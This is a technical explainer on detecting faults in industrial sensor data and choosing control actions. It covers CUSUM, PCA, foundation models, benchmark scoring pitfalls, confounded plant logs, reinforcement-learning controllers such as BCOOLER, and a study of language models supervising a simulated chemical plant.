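The median absolute deviation is the typical distance from the median. Suppose the standard deviation of the bearing temperature is usually 0.20°C and half of all windows fall within 0.04°C of that. A window with a standard deviation of 0.36°C would score (0.36 − 0.20) ÷ 0.04 = 4. The researchers average the scores across features, then average overlapping windows to get one score for each moment. They use medians because a few faulty windows barely change them. They calculate the medians from the whole recording, including readings taken after the moment being scored, whereas a live version could use only past data.

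The set of features affected the benchmark score more than anything else in the procedure. Changing it moved the score by 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.096 for changing how scores were combined and 0.031 for changing how features were picked from the set. None of the ten features measures the average level, so a bearing that sat steadily at 53°C would look almost normal, however well engineers tuned the rest of the detector.

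A longer window averages out more noise, but a new fault has to fill a good part of it before the features change much. A one-hour window may be fine for the bearing, but it would be useless for detecting a pressure surge.

The final step is to set a threshold above which a score becomes an alarm. Wen and Chen normally use the 95th percentile of the scores on training data, which requires no examples of faults. About 5% of normal windows will therefore exceed the threshold. At one score a minute, that is about 72 false alarms a day, which is acceptable for comparing models in a study but too many for a control room.

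### Statistical change detection

The oldest family of methods watches for a change in a simple statistic such as the average. The CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) is a standard example. It adds up small deviations until together they become too large to be chance:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − 50 − 0.5), with an alarm when S(t) is above 4

Here x(t) is the new reading, 50 is the normal temperature and 0.5 is an allowance for ordinary noise. The sum grows only when a reading is above 50.5°C. Starting from zero, five slightly warm readings give:

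| Reading | x(t), °C | Added to the sum | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 51.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 51.8 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 51.4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

The sum passes 4 at the fifth reading, although no single reading comes near the fixed limit of 53°C. The max(0, ...) stops the sum from going below zero. Without it, a week of slightly cool readings would build up a large negative total, and a real rise would have to cancel that total before it could trigger an alarm. Engineers run a second sum with the signs reversed to detect falls.

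The allowance and the alarm level determine how quickly the CUSUM reacts. A steady rise of one degree adds 0.5 per reading and triggers the alarm at the ninth reading. Doubling the alarm level to 8 would reduce false alarms, but the same rise would then take 17 readings to trigger the alarm. A single faulty reading of 55°C adds 4.5 and triggers the alarm immediately, so the sensor checks have to run before the CUSUM.

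The main weakness is that the normal value is fixed at 50°C. If the pump takes on a heavier load and its bearing runs at a healthy 52°C, the CUSUM adds 1.5 per reading and raises a false alarm at the third reading. Engineers can keep a different normal value for each load, but this gets complicated when the normal temperature also depends on the weather, the fluid and the speed. In that case it makes more sense to have a model predict the normal temperature and run the CUSUM on the difference between the actual and predicted temperatures.

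### Models whose error signals a fault

A forecasting model predicts the next reading from recent ones and from related sensors. The difference between the predicted and actual readings is the residual, and a large residual suggests a fault. If the model has learned that a bearing runs at about 50°C under a light load and 52°C under a heavier one, a reading of 52°C gives a residual near zero under the heavier load and about two degrees under the light load.

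A reconstruction model compresses the latest readings from all the sensors into a few numbers, then rebuilds the readings from them as closely as it can. It is trained on data from normal operation, so it only has to preserve the combinations of readings that occur there. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest version. A pump's motor current and flow usually rise and fall together, so PCA might summarise both with a single number for how hard the pump is working. If the inlet clogs and the flow drops while the current stays high, no value of that number can reproduce both readings, so the reconstruction error is large even though each reading is within its own normal range. An autoencoder is a neural network that does the same job but can also learn curved relationships between readings.

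With many sensors, engineers also have to decide how to combine the errors. Taking the largest error finds a fault that affects a single sensor, while adding the errors up finds a fault that disturbs many sensors slightly. Sensors with naturally noisy errors can dominate the result unless engineers rescale the errors. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested PCA on data from a water-distribution testbed, and changing only the rescaling raised its F1 score from 0.513 to 0.654. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are true) with recall (the share of faulty moments that the detector catches), and is high only when both are high.

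More elaborate models have added little. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators, Sarfraz and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.833 for PCA and 0.810 for the best of seven published methods, most of them deep neural networks. They then trained simple linear models to imitate two of those networks, and the F1 scores hardly changed, going from 0.810 to 0.808 and from 0.799 to 0.800. SWaT has known flaws, and Sarfraz and colleagues advise against using it as a benchmark. However, PCA also came first on their other multi-sensor datasets, so a plant should probably try it before buying anything more complicated.

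Both kinds of model flag anything unfamiliar, so a new product, a cleaning cycle or a repaired valve can raise the error as much as a fault does. The training data also have to be free of faults, because a model trained on months of readings from a worn bearing will reconstruct those readings with little error.

### Classifiers trained on labelled faults

A classifier learns from examples that people have given labels such as "normal", "worn bearing" or "blocked inlet". Naming the fault helps the operator know where to look, which an error score alone doesn't.

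*An IIoT machine model for achieving consistency in product quality* (Banerjee, Forkan and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier built for a food-processing plant to predict the quality of a batch during production. Each example was a snapshot of the sensor values, the machine settings and the latest changes to those settings. The changes matter because a machine just turned down from 90°C to 80°C is still cooling, so its readings will soon differ from those of a machine that has been at 80°C all day. The researchers chose a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the readings, because people can read each path through the tree as a rule. They report high accuracy, though for only one plant.

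Good labels are hard to get. In the food plant, each production run had one quality label, so if a run went wrong in its last ten minutes, hours of good snapshots could be labelled "poor". A maintenance log usually gives the day a technician replaced a bearing, which may be weeks after it began to fail. Wen and Chen faced a similar problem with simulated jet engines that ran until they failed. They counted the last 30 cycles before failure as high-risk, then repeated the test with 15, 20 and 40 cycles. The scores changed, but the pretrained model scored well below the small fitted models each time.

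It is also easy to overestimate a classifier's accuracy. Neighbouring windows from a failing machine are nearly identical, so if they are divided between the training and test data, the classifier can succeed by recognising the machine rather than the fault. Wen and Chen kept all the windows from each engine together, in either the training data or the test data. Anyone judging a vendor's accuracy claim should ask whether the vendor did the same.

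A pump may have only one bearing failure in five years, which gives a classifier very little to learn from. The classifier also has no label for a fault that has never happened, so it may confidently classify one as normal or as a different fault. Even plants with good fault records would therefore benefit from running a forecasting or reconstruction model alongside the classifier.

### Why most alarms can be false

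A detector can be accurate on almost every reading and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it produces one score a minute, wrongly flags 0.5% of normal minutes and catches a faulty minute 90% of the time. In 50 days it produces 72,000 scores. If only one of those minutes is faulty, the plant can expect:

false alarms: 71,999 × 0.005 ≈ 360

true alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

Only about one alarm in 400 is true. If each takes an operator five minutes to investigate, the plant spends 30 hours to find, on average, slightly less than one fault. As the formula in *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) makes explicit, precision depends on how common faults are as well as on the detector:

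precision = (recall × fault rate) ÷ (recall × fault rate + false alarms per reading)

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of 400, from 0.5% to about 0.00125%. Raising the threshold enough to achieve this would usually reduce recall a lot.

A common remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.005³, or one in eight million. The expected number of false alarms in 50 days falls from 360 to about 0.009, or roughly one every 15 years. However, the rule would almost certainly miss the fault in this example, which lasts only one minute. It would catch a fault lasting exactly three minutes about 73% of the time (0.9³), if the three detections are also independent. The rule also delays every alarm by at least two minutes, which matters when harm develops quickly.

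In a real plant, false alarms are rarely independent. A hot afternoon or a change of load can push the score over the threshold and keep it there for several minutes. Overlapping windows make this worse because neighbouring scores share most of their readings. Suppose the detector still flags 0.5% of normal minutes, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next minute. The 360 false alarms in 50 days then form about 72 separate episodes, of which 64% last at least three minutes. The rule therefore leaves about 46 false alarms, almost one a day. It removes only about a third of the episodes, whereas it would remove nearly all of them if false alarms were independent.

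A second sensor that fails for different reasons confirms a pattern better than another minute of the same signal. For the bearing, that could be a vibration sensor. Measuring the false-alarm rate is also better than calculating it. Engineers can run the detector on several weeks of normal operation, count the separate alarms and decide whether operators could handle that many. Operators who get too many alarms may ignore the real ones.

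### How benchmark scores mislead

Published scores are usually much better than one true alarm in 400, partly because faults are far more common in benchmarks than in plants. In the SWaT test data, about 12% of moments are anomalous. If the detector from the previous example had the same recall and false-alarm rate there, about 96% of its alarms would be true.

A bigger distortion comes from a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a fault lasts 100 minutes and the detector flags just one of them, the rule counts all 100 as detected. The original rationale was reasonable, since one alert may be enough for an operator to react. But one lucky hit then counts as 100 correct detections, while each false alarm still counts only once. A detector that flags 5% of all minutes at random has a 99.4% chance of hitting a 100-minute fault at least once.

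Researchers have measured how much this inflates the results. In a small example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment lifts the F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the detector's output. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores could match the best published methods under the rule. Sarfraz and colleagues repeated the test on SWaT by flagging each moment with a coin toss:

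| Method on SWaT | F1 with point adjustment | Ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer, a deep network | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| GDN, a deep network | 0.866 | 0.810 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 |

With point adjustment, the coin toss scored highest of all the methods tested on this dataset, so a buyer relying on those scores would have chosen a system that guesses at random.

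Some researchers have tried to fix the rule. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes versions that give credit only if the detector flags a set share of the fault, or only if it raises an alarm within the first few time steps. Another version gives credit only from the first correct alarm onwards, so a late detection scores lower. Rewarding early detection is closer to what a plant needs, because an alarm in the last minute of a fault is of little use.

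Other researchers have moved to new measures. A common one is VUS-PR, which combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds and allows for small errors in timing. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the new measures by feeding them meaningless scores on 250 single-sensor recordings. With one random attempt, the meaningless scores came within 10% of the best of six real detectors on 2% of recordings under VUS-PR and 11% under another measure, affiliation-F1. With the best of 41 attempts, they did so on 8% of recordings under VUS-PR and 98% under affiliation-F1. A developer who runs a model from many random starting points and reports only the best result benefits from the same effect, so readers need to know the number of attempts to judge the score.

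Even a good measure doesn't fix a badly chosen threshold. Sarfraz and colleagues followed the usual practice of picking the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the test data, but said they were uncomfortable with it. Plant operators can't do this because they don't know what faults will occur. They have to set the threshold using past data and accept how it performs on new data.

### What time-series foundation models change

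All the methods so far need data from the machine they monitor. A time-series foundation model is a large neural network already trained on recordings from many sources, so a plant can try it on a new machine without further training. This is called zero-shot use, and it would be most valuable for a newly installed pump with no history.

*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's TimesFM on SWaT. Detecting anomalies directly from its forecast errors gave an F1 close to zero. Feeding its internal representations of the data to a standard outlier detector raised the F1 to 0.480, still far below the 0.833 for PCA.

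The forecasts failed because the model adapted to the fault. It predicted each reading from the previous 100, so once a fault had filled that window, the model forecast the faulty behaviour accurately and the error disappeared. The error rose only when the fault began and when it ended. A bearing that jumped to 52°C and stayed there would cause one brief spike in the error. PCA doesn't have this problem because it compares readings with a fixed model of normal operation. Uray and colleagues suggest using forecasting models to detect when a change happens instead, which could work well if the system records that the change has occurred.

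That result came from one model on one flawed dataset. *ChronosAD* (2026) reported good results using a different foundation model, Chronos, to extract features and a purpose-built network to interpret them. Uray and colleagues can't tell whether the difference in results comes from the model, the data or the detector that reads the features.

Wen and Chen compared foundation models with small models they had fitted to normal data from each task. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. The table shows the best result for each kind of model, and figures are comparable only within a row.

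| Task | Small fitted model | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated jet engines close to failure | 0.896 | 0.308 |
| Sounds of faulty pumps | 0.728 | 0.589 |
| Building electricity meters with artificial faults | 0.164 | 0.158 |

Half of the pump recordings were faulty, so guessing would score about 0.5, and the foundation model scored only slightly higher. On the electricity meters, TimesFM gave the most accurate forecasts, but its detection wasn't clearly better. All the models did poorly with stuck sensors and flat lines, which a basic check for readings that have stopped changing would often catch. The small engine model took up 14 kilobytes and needed 0.3 milliseconds per calculation, against 138 megabytes and 13 milliseconds for the foundation model. Both are fast enough for one score a minute, but only the small one would fit in a simple controller. Wen and Chen didn't test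 fine-tuning (further training on the plant's own data), which might have narrowed the gap.

Foundation models do better on TSB-AD, a benchmark that *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes as 350 single-sensor and 180 multi-sensor recordings from 40 datasets. Attia El Hili and colleagues compared their simple procedure with the published VUS-PR scores for the single-sensor part:

| Detector | Pretrained on other recordings? | VUS-PR |
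|---|---|---|
| Time-RCD with MAFT | Yes | 0.59 |
| Ten hand-made features plus features written by a language model | No | 0.588 |
| Ten hand-made features | No | 0.529 |
| Time-RCD alone | Yes | 0.52 |
| StreamVAE, the best neural network without pretraining | No | 0.45 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.39 |

Pretraining clearly helps some models, but the best of them only matched simple statistics after a language model suggested better features for the statistical method. The language model was given plots of normal and faulty windows and asked to write ten short functions to tell them apart. For recordings of human activity, it proposed several measures of the average level, which the hand-made set of features lacked. The language model did not score the data itself, so engineers could read and test each function before using it.

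A more promising way to use foundation models is to give them an example of normal operation. Lan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anlu* that the same pattern can be normal in one operating regime and a fault in another. For example, a missing pulse is a fault when the machine should produce one on every cycle, but not when it normally skips some. Their detector takes a recording of normal operation as a second input, so a plant can switch it to a new regime by changing the recording instead of retraining the model.

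To make the model use the normal recording, Lan and colleagues trained it with the same signal paired with two different normal recordings, chosen so that part of the signal was faulty when compared with one and normal when compared with the other. A model that ignores the recordings has to give that part the same fault probability *p* both times. Its average training error is then −½ log *p* − ½ log(1 − *p*), which is at least log 2, the value at *p* = ½. The model can get a lower error only by using the recordings.

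On the single-sensor part of TSB-AD, this raised the VUS-PR from 0.542 for the underlying foundation model to 0.607. When the researchers replaced the normal recording with zeros, the score fell to 0.499, which is good evidence that the recording's content made the difference. The true recording helped on only 248 of the 350 series. Annotated faults also appeared in 35 of the supposedly normal recordings. A plant would face the same risk. If the person choosing the recording picks a week when the bearing was already worn, the detector will treat the wear as normal.

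## Choosing an action from the pattern

Once a model has recognised that a bearing is wearing out, an operator could still slow the pump, switch to a spare or leave the worn pump running until the weekend. The best choice depends on what each action would cause. Plant records are an unreliable guide to those effects because they show what followed when past operators chose an action for their own reasons, and a model that takes over will choose it for different reasons.

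### When a correlation reverses

Box (1966), in *Use and Abuse of Regression*, gives an example from a chemical plant. The process sometimes froths, and raising the pressure reduces the froth, so operators raise the pressure whenever froth appears. Nobody suspects that an impurity is causing the frothing. Suppose the impurity also lowers the yield, while extra pressure raises it slightly. With invented numbers, the yields might be:

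| Feed | Yield at 2 bar | Yield at 3 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 92% |
| Impure | 80% | 82% |

In both rows of the table, higher pressure gives a better yield. However, operators run clean batches at 2 bar and impure ones at 3 bar, so the log contains only the 90% and 82% yields. A model trained on the log learns that the yield is eight points lower at high pressure. This predicts the yield well as long as the operators keep to their procedure. But if the model takes control and lowers the pressure to improve the yield, the yield of impure batches falls from 82% to 80% and the froth comes back.

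Box argued that predicting from passive observation is a different problem from improving a process by interfering with it. Thirty years later, in *Quality Quandaries*, Box (1996) made the same point about "happenstance data", or records that did not come from a planned experiment. A regression on such data may predict future values well and still be totally misleading about causes.

The difference has a standard notation. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ in the logged cases where someone took action a in state s. P(s′ | s, do(a)) is the probability of reaching s′ if a controller takes action a in state s, regardless of why people took it in the past. Choosing an action requires the second probability, but an ordinary model fitted to a log estimates the first.

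*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works through a case in which an owner can keep an engine or replace it. In half of all periods the engine has a 30% chance of deteriorating, and in the other half it has a 70% chance. The owner keeps it in 25% of the low-risk periods and 75% of the high-risk ones, but the log omits the risk. Among the periods when the owner kept the engine, the share in which it deteriorated is

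(0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7) ÷ (0.25 + 0.75) = 60%

Under a policy of always keeping the engine, it would deteriorate in only 50% of periods, because the policy would keep it equally often at both levels of risk. The log therefore overstates the risk of keeping the engine.

If the log records the missing variable z, engineers can correct the error by estimating the effect separately for each value of z and then averaging:

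P(s′ | s, do(a)) = sum over z of P(s′ | s, a, z) × P(z | s)

In the survey's simulation, this correction brought the estimate to 49.8%. It works only if the log contains examples of the action under every condition. In the frothing process, the log has no clean batch at 3 bar and no impure batch at 2 bar, so measuring the impurity wouldn't be enough. Someone would also have to run a few batches with those missing combinations.

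Plant operators also act on things that no sensor records. An operator might slow a pump because it rattles, and the log would show only that the speed fell and the pump later failed. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) addresses logged decisions that reflect information the learning system never receives, and warns that learning directly from such data can produce a biased policy. Kim and Zabih (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, study a related problem in which the log contains the relevant information but the live system doesn't have it, as with a laboratory result that arrives two hours after the sample. They point out that the error can grow over a sequence of decisions, because each action changes later readings and actions.

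### The decision problem

Engineers describe the choice of actions in a standard form. At each step t, the controller observes the state s(t), takes an action a(t) and receives a reward r(t), and the plant moves to a new state. The aim is to find the policy π that will

maximise the expected value of r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … + γᵀ r(T)

subject to x ≤ a(t) ≤ y at every step, and c(future states) ≤ u

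The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a saving ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of the same saving now. T is the number of steps the controller looks ahead. In the cooling trials, the state was the 50 readings, the action was the twelve settings, and the reward was the negative of the energy used. The bounds x and y might keep a chiller's setpoint between 40 and 52°F. The quantity c might be the highest supply-water temperature over the next 15 minutes, and u its limit of 45°F.

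A controller can guarantee that its actions stay within bounds because it chooses them, but it can't guarantee this for future readings, which also depend on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs. Bloor and colleagues therefore make the limit on readings probabilistic, requiring the state to stay within its permitted range with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. At one decision every five minutes, even δ = 0.01 would permit about three breaches a day.

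Much of the research on reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement that limits only the expected total of violations. A policy could meet it and still overheat a reactor occasionally, as long as the average stayed low. Bloor and colleagues consider this inadequate for most engineering systems. Another approach is to reduce the reward whenever a violation occurs, but then somebody has to decide how many kilowatt-hours a degree of excess temperature is worth. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get such figures from the people who ran the buildings, so they kept the constraints separate from the reward.

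### Rules, optimisers and learned policies

The simplest way to choose an action is a fixed rule triggered by a detection, such as "if the bearing alarm sounds, slow the pump by 10%". People can read the rule, test every branch and get the same answer each time. This works well when there are few possible actions and the right one is obvious. However, a rule also acts on false alarms. With the detector described earlier, which raised about 360 false alarms in 50 days, the pump would slow down needlessly about seven times a day. Rules also become coarse when many conditions interact. The rule-based controller in the cooling trials used one fixed setpoint for the condenser water, although the best temperature depended on the weather, the load and the number of machines running.

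An optimiser uses a model to predict the results of many possible actions and picks the best one that satisfies the constraints. MPC does this with equations that engineers write, but the model can also be a neural network trained on plant data. Engineers can inspect the predictions behind each choice, and if a limit changes, they can usually enter the new value without retraining the model. However, an optimiser tends to choose actions whose benefits the model overestimates. If the model wrongly predicts that an unusual combination of settings saves a lot of energy, the optimiser will choose that combination.

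Reinforcement learning can avoid the search by training a network that turns the current readings directly into an action, so most of the computation happens beforehand. Bloor and colleagues report a policy for batch bioreactors that outperformed nonlinear MPC in three case studies and needed much less computation while running. Reinforcement learning also suits decisions whose benefits come later, such as accepting a slow start-up in exchange for a steadier process. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on start-ups and changes of product grade, calls this trade-off between immediate and later benefits the method's key advantage. However, training takes a lot of experience, a change in the limits may require more training, and it is difficult to make the network's output obey complicated constraints.

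Timing is a good basis for choosing between ordinary optimisation and reinforcement learning. Bloor and colleagues point out that ordinary optimisation is sufficient when the process settles long before prices or demand change, because each decision is then nearly independent of the next. For example, a plant that settles in ten minutes and whose electricity price changes once a day probably doesn't need reinforcement learning. Planning over a sequence of decisions becomes necessary when the process and the economics change at similar speeds.

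Engineers can also combine these methods. In one design that Bloor and colleagues describe, a learned policy sets an economic schedule and an MPC controller follows it while enforcing the constraints.

### How BCOOLER chooses its settings

BCOOLER, the algorithm in the two commercial cooling trials, combines reinforcement learning with a search over possible actions. Luo and colleagues chose a search because the plant had 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on future readings, and they saw no easy way to train a policy network that would obey them all.

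Every five minutes, BCOOLER takes in the 50 readings and fills short gaps with recent values. It then generates candidate actions, each a complete set of twelve settings. With only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations. BCOOLER builds them one setting at a time, drops those that break a constraint on the settings, and keeps at most about 100,000. Most candidate values are close to the current setting, which allows fine adjustment, and a few are further away.

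Ten neural networks then evaluate every candidate. Each network takes 62 numbers, the 50 readings and the twelve settings, and produces 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are the highest or lowest values that the constrained readings will reach in that time. The networks have the same structure but start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order. Their predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to differ for rare ones. BCOOLER uses the average of the networks' predictions as its own prediction and their standard deviation, or spread, as a measure of uncertainty.

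It discards an action if, for any constrained reading with an upper limit,

predicted mean + α × spread > limit

From the remaining actions, it normally picks the one with the lowest value of

predicted power + α × spread of the power

The number α sets how cautious BCOOLER is, and the researchers used α = 1. Suppose the water temperature must stay at or below 8.0°C and there are only four candidates:

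| Action | Power, kW | Power plus spread | Temperature, °C | Temperature plus spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 ± 8 | 418 | 7.4 ± 0.3 | 7.7 | Allowed |
| B | 380 ± 10 | 390 | 7.8 ± 0.4 | 8.2 | Discarded |
| C | 395 ± 30 | 425 | 7.2 ± 0.3 | 7.5 | Allowed |
| D | 400 ± 6 | 406 | 7.5 ± 0.2 | 7.7 | Chosen |

B has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature of 7.8°C is within the limit, but the spread of the networks' temperature predictions is too large for BCOOLER to accept it. C has a lower predicted power than D, but BCOOLER chooses D because the spread of the power predictions is only 6 kW for D and 30 kW for C. With α = 0, BCOOLER would ignore these spreads and choose B.

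The spread measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how wrong they are. All ten learn from the same data, so they can make the same mistake. Ten networks trained on the frothing log would all predict that high pressure lowers the yield, and the spread would be small. BCOOLER's caution therefore gives some protection in unfamiliar situations but almost none against a misleading correlation.

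The researchers retrained the networks every day with the latest data. Each day added only about 300 examples, and a month about 10,000. The networks estimate how good various actions are, based on what happened under the existing policy. The search then uses those estimates to choose better actions, which produce the next day's data. In reinforcement learning, this cycle is called policy iteration. BCOOLER had to act conservatively enough to run a real building while still varying its actions enough to keep learning.

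Decisions about switching chillers need a two-hour forecast, which is longer than the 15-minute horizon, so they stayed with the hand-written rules. The researchers chose a fixed horizon rather than a discount partly because building managers find "energy over the next 15 minutes" easier to understand.

### Teaching the networks what the settings do

The researchers' first networks often predicted well without using the settings. Searching for good settings with such a network is useless because it gives every candidate nearly the same score.

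Ordinary accuracy figures didn't reveal the problem, so the researchers wrote tests for it. They took a real moment from the data, changed one setting, and compared the predicted change in energy with what cooling engineers expected. In one test, they moved a chiller's setpoint half a degree above and below 42°F. Another test concerned the number of chillers. Running two takes more power than running one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW of cooling), but less at 800 tons. To show this from the log, they compared only periods with similar outdoor conditions, because hot weather raises both power use and the number of chillers running.

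The researchers eventually had a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to put a new model into service. They also cut the number of inputs to make the networks rely on the settings. Some changes made the predictions less accurate overall, but the researchers accepted that to get a better estimate of the settings' effects. Someone evaluating a vendor's model could ask for the same kind of test, because a model that predicts energy use to within 1% may still have learned nothing about the effect of the setpoint it will change.

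The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The researchers suspected that the fixed rules had made the pumps change in step with other conditions, and that the networks therefore couldn't separate the effects. They solved this by training only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, even though they had about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller. They didn't have time to test each fix separately, so we can't tell how much each one contributed to the energy savings of about 9% and 13% in the two trials.

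### When no action survives

Raising α makes BCOOLER more cautious, but setting α too high leaves it with no options. With α = 3 in the example above, the temperature plus three times the spread would be 8.3°C for A, 9.0°C for B and 8.1°C for C and D, all of which exceed the limit.

When every candidate action has failed a test that people set, BCOOLER returns control to the rule-based controller instead of picking the least bad candidate. The rule-based controller therefore tends to take over in unusual situations, when the networks are most likely to disagree.

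In the cooling trials, some of these failures came from the constraints. Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some of the limits conflicted, so no combination of settings could satisfy them all. The researchers traced the conflicts and worked with Trane to remove them. They also compared BCOOLER's choices with the rule-based controller's, and several times found that the controller was taking sensible actions that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited. Frequent handovers may therefore be caused by errors in the limits rather than in the model.

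### Exploring on a live plant

A model that always takes the action it currently rates highest learns little about the other actions. Reinforcement learning handles this through exploration, which means sometimes taking an action for the information it provides. A bad experiment does no harm in a simulator, but on a live plant it uses energy, wears equipment and affects people.

BCOOLER explored in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day. It removed the actions that it predicted would break a constraint, as usual, and then treated uncertainty about power as an advantage:

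exploration score = −predicted power + α × spread of the power

The system chose at random, with a probability proportional to exp(β × score), so actions with better scores were more likely. In the example with α = 1, the scores are −402 for A, −365 for C and −394 for D. The researchers' setting of β = 0.01 gives C a 41% chance, D 31% and A 28%, while B remains excluded. C becomes the most likely choice because the networks disagree about it and it might turn out to perform well.

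In an office building, the main risk of this kind of exploration is wasting energy for a few minutes, which is a reasonable risk to take. Exploration would be much harder to justify for a reactor's feed rate. The filter that keeps it within the constraints relies on the same networks that exploration is meant to improve, and their predictions are least reliable for the most informative experiments. In a hazardous process, engineers would do better to plan a few changes, with a person watching, than to let a model choose them at random.

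### Learning from the log alone

If exploration is too dangerous or expensive, the alternative is offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed log without further interaction with the plant. Most plants have years of records, so the approach is attractive. *HOFLON* describes the usual source of these logs as an unknown mixture of manual operation and supervisory control.

The main hazard is that the policy will overrate actions nobody has tried. Many methods learn a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. A common way to learn it is to move Q(s, a) towards

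r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all possible next actions a′)

The log records the reward r and the next state s′, but not what would have followed from every next action a′. The network has to estimate those values, and taking the highest one selects estimates that are too optimistic. Suppose 100 untried settings would all use 400 kW, and the network's predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 kW. The lowest prediction will be about 375 kW, a saving of 25 kW that doesn't exist. The inflated value then becomes part of the training target for the previous state, so the error spreads backwards through the sequence.

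An offline policy can't try its actions on the plant during training, so it never gets the disappointing results that would correct overestimated values. Training also pushes it towards the actions whose values are most overestimated. BCOOLER avoids part of this problem by training on the power use and sensor readings recorded in the 15 minutes after each action, rather than on its own estimates of later values.

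Conservative Q-learning is a common remedy. It adds a penalty during training:

penalty = log(sum over all actions of exp(Q(s, a))) − Q(s, logged action)

Suppose the network gives three actions the values 5, 4 and 9, and operators always took the action valued at 5. The penalty is about 4.0, almost all of it from the untried action valued at 9. Training reduces the penalty by lowering that value and raising the value of the logged action. The policy then tends to choose what operators have done before, unless the log contains good evidence for another action.

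Because of this caution, the policy may do little more than copy the operators. In the cooling trials, the old rules never produced some of the best combinations of settings, so a strictly conservative policy trained on the old log would have had no basis for choosing them. Offline learning is of little use when a fixed rule made every decision. It is most useful when different operators have handled similar situations in different ways, because the log then allows their choices to be compared.

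A log also makes it difficult to judge a new policy before using it. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the logged episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight of an episode is the product, over all its steps, of

probability of the action under the new policy ÷ probability of the action under the old one

If the old controller always set a chiller to 44°F and the new policy always chooses 43°F, the weight of every episode is zero and the log provides no estimate. Bloor and colleagues consider this a fundamental obstacle, since most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always respond to the same readings in the same way. Even if the old controller acted somewhat randomly, few episodes might match the new policy's choices. If it matched them half the time at each of an hour's twelve steps, only one hour in 4,096 would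 match throughout, and the estimate would depend on a handful of hours. The method also assumes that the plant hasn't changed since the log began.

Several projects have therefore used the log only as a starting point. Bloor and colleagues describe a pH controller for an open bioreactor that learned first from the records of a PID controller and then from daily updates on the real process. This reduces exploration but doesn't eliminate it.

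### Language models as supervisors

All these methods work best in conditions similar to those in the training data or the design. When a plant leaves those conditions, operators must diagnose the problem from incomplete and contradictory readings, then decide whether to adjust, wait or shut down. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) tested whether large reasoning models could do this. These are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, used general-purpose models with no training for the task.

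The experiment ran on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements. Ordinary feedback loops ran the plant, and the language model supervised them. Alarms and a check every two hours activated the model, up to twelve times in a 48-hour run. Each time, it received a summary of the alarms, the trends and the estimated time until each limit would be reached. It could test an action in a simulator that had no information about the actual disturbance.

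The model then had to return one action and one diagnosis from a list of twelve. It could change one of nine setpoints, switch on one of two sets of protective controls that engineers had already built, start one of four prepared procedures, do nothing, or shut the plant down. It could not move a valve directly. A separate program checked each proposal before the plant applied it, and the simulation added a three-minute delay for the decision.

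Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs. In five scenarios, the basic controls were sufficient, so the right response was to do nothing. In five others, the basic controls let the reactor pressure rise until the plant shut down automatically. The remaining three required a change of product grade that the basic controls couldn't follow. A run succeeded if the plant stayed within all its hard limits for 48 hours without shutting down.

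| Supervisor | Successful runs out of 39 | Runs with a correct diagnosis | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic controls only | 24 | – | – |
| Engineered advanced controls | 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74% | $0.07 |

All the language models did much better than the basic controls, and the best of them did as well as the controls that experts had designed for this plant. But a short list of fixed rules, given the same information and permitted actions, kept the plant within its limits just as well. The advanced controls already contained the solution, and a supervisor only had to switch them on. The study is weak evidence that a plant needs a language model to choose actions in such cases.

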